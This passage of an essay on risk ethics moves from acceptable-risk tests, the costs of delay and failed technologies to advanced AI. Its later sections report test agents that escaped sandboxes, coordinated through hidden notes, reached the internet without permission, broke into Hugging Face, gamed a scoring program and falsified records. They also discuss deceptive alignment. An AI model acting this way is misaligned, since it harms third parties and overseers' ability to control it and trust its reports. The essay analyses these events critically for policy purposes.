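Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, proposed a similar but stricter test, under which a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He was objecting to cost-benefit analyses that add up gains and losses across the whole population. A project can pass such an analysis even if it makes a few people miserable, as long as the winners gain enough to be able to compensate them. The winners don't have to pay, and people who often lose may reasonably doubt that their turn to win will come.

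He compared two people who live beside the same factory. One is a middle-aged worker who chose the house because it was cheap and close to his job. The other is a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the factory arrived. A limit on pollution at the factory gate is the same for both, although only the worker chose the risk and benefits from it.

Taken literally, the test would block a technology that saved thousands of people if it left even one person worse off, and almost every technology leaves someone worse off. Fischhoff wanted a workable compromise. If a technology failed the test, its makers would have to improve the terms for the people it left worse off or show why it deserved an exception. Koopman's rule that driverless cars should not substantially raise the risk for any identifiable group is close to this.

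Early airbags would have failed a test of acceptable risk because they endangered young children, which would have been a reason to redesign airbags rather than abandon them. Waymo's cars might pass the test on risk to pedestrians, but it is harder to say whether they would pass on risk to road workers.

Compensation can make an unequal risk fairer if someone pays it. Since 1988 the United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A similar fund for driverless cars would help injured bystanders, and the cost would give companies another reason to prevent crashes. But it couldn't compensate someone who had died, and promising money to the victim's family doesn't make a careless design acceptable.

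Individual consent is impossible on a public road, since nobody can ask every pedestrian. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. In 2016 he proposed 16 conditions for doing it responsibly, including these:

- There is no other reasonable way to get the knowledge.
- The people running the experiment monitor it, contain the risks and can stop.
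- They increase its scale gradually.
- A democratically legitimate body has approved it.
- Vulnerable people are excluded, get extra protection or stand to gain more.

Approval by an elected government is a weak substitute for personal consent, since some voters may have opposed it and children cannot vote. But people accept traffic laws and hospitals on the same basis, and government approval is much better than approval by the company that will profit. Uber's trial in Tempe would have failed on monitoring and containment even if Arizona's approval was adequate.

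### Learning from a death and planning on one

Crash investigators try to learn from a loss that has already happened. A developer decides to release a product before any crash, when the developer can still prevent some of the deaths, so learning from those deaths afterwards doesn't show that the release was right.

However, it can't always be wrong to go ahead with something that is expected to cause some deaths. Anyone who builds a long motorway can predict that people will die on it, and regulators who allow an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically once in a billion flight hours accept some risk of deaths. Neither the motorway nor the airliner depends on anyone dying, and both would work better if no one did.

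Some versions of the precedent argument rely on deaths to provide information, as when a developer releases a product so that accidents will reveal its faults. This is close to using people as test equipment, which is why the rules for medical experiments require consent. The delay argument differs because it treats early deaths as an unwanted side effect of saving more people, and it becomes stronger if those deaths can be avoided.

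In practice, it is hard to separate releasing a car to save lives from releasing it to learn from crashes, because the company will learn from crashes either way. One can look at what the company does about deaths it could prevent. A company that puts attentive safety drivers in its cars, studies near misses and repairs known faults doesn't need deaths to learn. Tesla couldn't excuse the later Autopilot deaths as necessary to discover a problem that investigators had already described.

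### Technologies that only killed people

People who cite aviation and cars to argue for accepting new risks leave out technologies that failed, such as airships. The British airship R101 crashed in France on its way to India in 1930, seven years before the Hindenburg burned. The crash killed 48 people, and Britain gave up its airship programme.

Other failed technologies did far more harm. In the 1920s Americans could buy bottled radium water as a tonic. The industrialist Eben Byers drank a great deal of it and died in 1932, and no one ever developed a safe radium tonic. The World Health Organization estimates that asbestos still kills more than 200,000 people a year. Dozens of countries banned it because they had found no safe way to keep using it widely.

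Suppose ten new technologies each kill 1,000 people in their early years. Three become safe and useful, and each of those later saves 5,000 lives. Someone who studies only the three successes will count 15,000 lives saved and 3,000 deaths, or five lives saved for each death. All ten together caused 10,000 deaths, which makes it one and a half lives saved for each death. If only two had succeeded, the number of lives saved would have equaled the number of deaths.

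These numbers are invented, and nobody has properly counted the real ones. Counting them would be difficult, partly because failed technologies sometimes teach lessons useful elsewhere. Doctors studied the women who had swallowed radium while painting watch dials, and the exposure limits based on their injuries later protected people who worked with plutonium. People also abandon some bad technologies before they have killed many users.

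Wildavsky could reply that nobody knows at the start which technologies will succeed, so a society that tried only those certain to succeed would try almost nothing. That is true, but it supports small trials more than wide release, because if seven out of ten technologies are going to fail, it matters a great deal whether each failure kills ten people or 1,000.

### The harm done by refusing

Critics of cautious regulation reply that nobody can prove a complicated technology safe in advance. Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation* warns that many important projects would never start if innovators had to meet a high standard of proof, and that complete studies of complex projects are often not feasible. The 275 million miles needed to test a driverless car's death rate illustrate the problem. This is a strong objection to demanding perfect safety, which Hansson and Fischhoff don't do.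 A developer who cannot prove that a car will never kill anyone is still responsible for running the tests that are possible.

A very strict risk limit can also impose burdens that far outweigh its benefits. Econlib notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses a threshold of one extra death per million people exposed for a lifetime, while each of us has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any hour. Applied to cars in a country of 340 million people, that threshold would allow about five deaths a year, so the roads would have to be about 8,000 times safer than they are now. A regulator who held driverless cars to that threshold would in effect ban them and leave people to drive themselves.

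Money spent on tiny risks isn't available for larger ones. Zeckhauser and Viscusi, in *Risk Within Reason*, argue that Americans pay too much for smaller health gains than they could get, because regulators concentrate on equipment and neglect human error. The Cato Institute's *The Perils of Risk Avoidance* goes further, arguing that the search for absolute safety defeats itself because people die younger if it makes them much poorer. That is plausible for a policy that holds back a whole economy, but much less so for an extra year of tests on one product, unless the product would save many lives.

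Regulation can also favour an old danger over a new and smaller one. Huber argued in *Exorcists versus Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) that federal safety rules often aggravate the hazards they are meant to prevent. New products need a regulator's approval before they can be sold, while existing products usually stay on the market until somebody proves them harmful. For example, a driverless-car company has to satisfy California's officials about every kind of road, but a careless human driver keeps a licence until something goes wrong.

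Delaying a new technology can kill people just as releasing it too early can, but nobody can name the people who die because of delay. No family knows that its relative would have survived if airbags had arrived a year earlier. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that people will give much more to save a particular child than to prevent an unknown number of deaths. This preference is understandable, but it makes the victims of delay easy to ignore.

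A cyclist hit by a drunk driver didn't consent to the rules that allow people to drive, just as Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by a self-driving Uber test car, didn't consent to Uber's tests. Many philosophers think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, and on that view a company needs a stronger justification for each death it causes than for each one it doesn't prevent. But that distinction gives less support to a regulator who bans a car already known to be much safer than human drivers, because the regulator is stopping other people from preventing deaths. The regulator owes the public an explanation for that.

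## The argument applied to advanced AI

Defenders of rapid progress in AI often argue that delay would kill people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that preventing AI from saving people is "a form of murder". A reply in Fortune (2023) raised the lives that AI might end. The argument against delay has to subtract those deaths from the lives saved, and estimates of the deaths from advanced AI range from very few people to everyone.

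OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a version of the precedent argument in which no deaths are expected. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks, would arrive in one jump, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. It also borrows from aerospace the practice of layering defences, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail.

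Fortune (2025) quoted two critics of this approach. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, said it works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's next systems would differ so little from its last ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said gradual release could expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers had dealt with it.

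The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different lesson from history. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe early aviation as a race to the bottom on safety, like steamboats and mining, in which companies left other people to bear the consequences of accidents until regulators intervened. They think AI will spread slowly in dangerous uses, because organisations will want to see a system work reliably in less critical ones first. They cite Waymo's success, and the failures of Uber and Cruise, as evidence that the market can reward safety. But they accept that the market did not do this for social media, because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's product.

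### Deaths of chatbot users

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where chatbots play characters. His mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

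OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Developers had already seen a related weakness in early 2023, a year before Setzer's death. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Microsoft's Bing chatbot "went off the rails" in long conversations, apparently because its makers had not expected conversations to last more than a few exchanges. Testers could have looked for the same weakness by playing a distressed teenager for hundreds of messages.

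OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s. By September 2026 California's legislature had passed SB 1119, a bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. The bill would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Chris Lehane is head of global affairs at OpenAI, which supports the bill.

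Deaths caused by chatbots are much harder to count. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some of them would have been in danger without a chatbot, and some may have got help from one. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, including the one over Setzer's death, so no court decided what caused it.

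### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, in closed computing environments with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees told a security conference the trouble had begun in May. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

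| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on a shared software server | Had not foreseen this use of the server |
| By 26 May | Got onto the internet without permission | One team noticed some of this, but the work continued |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | An alarm went off, and staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
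| 4–6 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Took it offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found |
| 8 July | Found a new way to leave notes, then a new way out | Had resumed the tests the day before |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't know |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Stopped the test and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in |

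Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, then studied the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the notes to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 joined the attack. Most often they joined to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it.

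On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, it also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The post described how another model, in limited internal use, had got round restrictions that earlier models had followed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That seems fair for a small, monitored trial. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in were also in a limited trial, but staff did not act firmly enough on what they saw.

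The break-in led to much larger changes. OpenAI stopped training and running the main model involved, removed the server from that part of its research systems and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and began to rewrite its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By September, Lehane was writing that confidence in safety must increasingly "set the pace of AI progress", and that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough.

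OpenAI could probably have learned most of this in May or June. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Other companies had also seen similar behaviour. In May, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers knowingly acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These were clearly near misses, and as with the helicopters near Washington's airport, people had the records before the accident.

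### How AI failures differ from crashes

Engineers could learn from air crashes because a crash was usually visible, separate from other crashes, limited in size and traceable to a cause they could fix before the next one. AI failures have only some of these features.

The chatbot deaths became public because families found the conversations and went to court. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. Some agents also falsified the record of what they had done. Greenblatt found deliberately false output in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the examples were trial runs that a reader could easily spot.

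Two aeroplanes with the same flaw crash independently of each other, but the agents shared their discoveries. Within hours, hundreds of them were using a technique that one had devised against Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material that earlier ones had left behind to regain control of the server. Chatbot users don't pass on a fault in this way, but everyone using the same model is exposed to the same fault.

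Both kinds of failure were limited in size. The lawsuits concern individual deaths, and the break-in injured nobody. But the break-in stayed small partly because the agents were only trying to get a better test score, and partly because Hugging Face's defenders caught them after OpenAI's own barriers had failed.

Investigators have traced the cause of the break-in more successfully than anyone has traced the causes of the chatbot deaths. OpenAI could read the agents' written reasoning. It found that some test tasks had been impossible to solve honestly, and that earlier training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught. It later found that running the models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce their tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. It thinks an even more thorough one would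 benefit from experiments in which researchers remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

The early July repair failed within days. The agents that found the new route came from a model trained while the earlier notes were available, so they may have learned the habit from them. Engineers who strengthen a wing don't face this problem, because a wing can't search for a way around the repair. A developer does have one advantage over an aircraft maker, because it can withdraw every copy of a model that it runs itself, but it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

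### When one error could be final

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error can't work for threats to humanity's survival, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, applies this to AI systems powerful enough to overpower humanity. He argues that people can practise on weaker systems, but they must get the first one this powerful right on their first attempt, and it will differ from everything they practised on. He and Nate Soares want governments to ban advanced AI worldwide.

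OpenAI answers that systems improve in steps, so smaller failures will come first and show what to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. The break-in gives this view some support, because it was a limited failure that exposed a fault in training and led OpenAI to pause a much larger training run.

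However, the break-in also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect AI's risks to come mainly from deployment rather than development. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer had a chance to reject it. Their advice to strengthen the defences of possible victims has held up better, because Hugging Face stopped the attack.

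Yudkowsky's side can also reply that small failures may not resemble the large one. A capable system might behave well in tests and cause harm only once it has enough power to succeed, which is called deceptive alignment. Developers would then wrongly trust the system because it passed its tests, as de Havilland trusted the Comet after its pressure tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it. The break-in doesn't settle this, because the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

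Small failures are good evidence about faults that appear in weak AI systems, but they can't rule out a fault that appears only in a system strong enough to do irreversible damage. Aviation offers no precedent for damage on that scale, because no crash could have killed everyone. Missile engineers in the 1960s stopped relying mainly on accidents to learn about faults, even though the losses they faced were far smaller than the loss of everyone.

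### Weighing delay against extinction

If advanced AI could save many lives but could also kill everyone, the best time to release it depends on how large each effect is. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

Suppose the AI raises people's consumption by 10 per cent a year, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, and a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it. Running the AI for another year then gains 10 per cent of a year's consumption, against an expected loss of 6 per cent (1 per cent of six years' consumption), so it is worth doing. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive. Running the AI is no longer worth it once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

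If doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, the planner should stop after 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If it cuts that value to a quarter, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead of money, and only for people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. Under these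 assumptions, launching it at once gives people more years on average than never launching it, as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years to people's lives on average, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The limit is much lower if people can make AI safer by waiting. In Bostrom's basic timing model, each year of waiting reduces the risk, but about 2.5 per cent of people die that year and miss the benefits. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

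(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the current yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r measures how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent of its value each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The best time to launch is then when the risk reaches 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 30 per cent takes four and a half years to fall that far. The table changes one assumption at a time.

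| Assumptions | Best wait | Extinction risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk starts at 30% and falls by 10% a year; success gives 1,400 years of life | 4.5 years | 19% |
| Risk starts at 10% | None | 10% |
| Risk falls by only 2% a year | None | 30% |
| Risk falls by 50% a year | 3.1 years | 3% |
| Success gives 60 years of life | 15 years | 6% |
| Future generations count ten times as much as people alive now | 33 years | 1% |

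In the third row, it is best under the model to accept a 30 per cent chance of extinction, because safety work is so slow that people would die of other causes while they waited. The last row counts future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves out of his paper, and this changes the answer more than any other assumption does. He notes that very long delays can be best if future people count.

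In his more detailed models, safety improves fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore leans towards moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full release. He adds that the analysis alone doesn't support any policy, and that a badly managed pause could push the work into secret or military projects. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

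Nobody has good numbers to put into these models. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there are no similar past events from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so forecasts are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Researchers could check RAND's assumptions about driverless cars against the road record as it grew, but they can't check forecasts of extinction that way. The models also average over people whose interests conflict, since an 80-year-old gains from an early launch while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. A single launch date would impose the risk on many people who would refuse it.

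These models give only limited support to Andreessen's claim. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take time to spread. Delaying one model by three months for testing would therefore cause far fewer deaths than occur worldwide in three months.

### What AI law has copied from aviation

American states have started to require incident reports and outside audits, both long familiar in aviation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly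 independent audits, which will start in 2028.

These laws resemble accident reporting more closely than near-miss reporting. California's law lists four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody and happened during a test, might not count. Lehane wants to require companies to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into, even during development, and supports federal reporting of other serious incidents.

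Some legal duties also apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so a dangerous model trained with less could be exempt from them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, uses such thresholds, but the company's own safety rules don't.

Outside investigators still depend heavily on the company they are investigating. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, and they took no payment. But their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs would work. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, with access to the models, staff and training data. None of the three state laws creates an independent investigator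 like the NTSB.

These laws also have no equivalent of aviation's strictest rule, that an airliner may not carry passengers until a regulator has certified it. None of them requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, let alone before testing one internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents got out.
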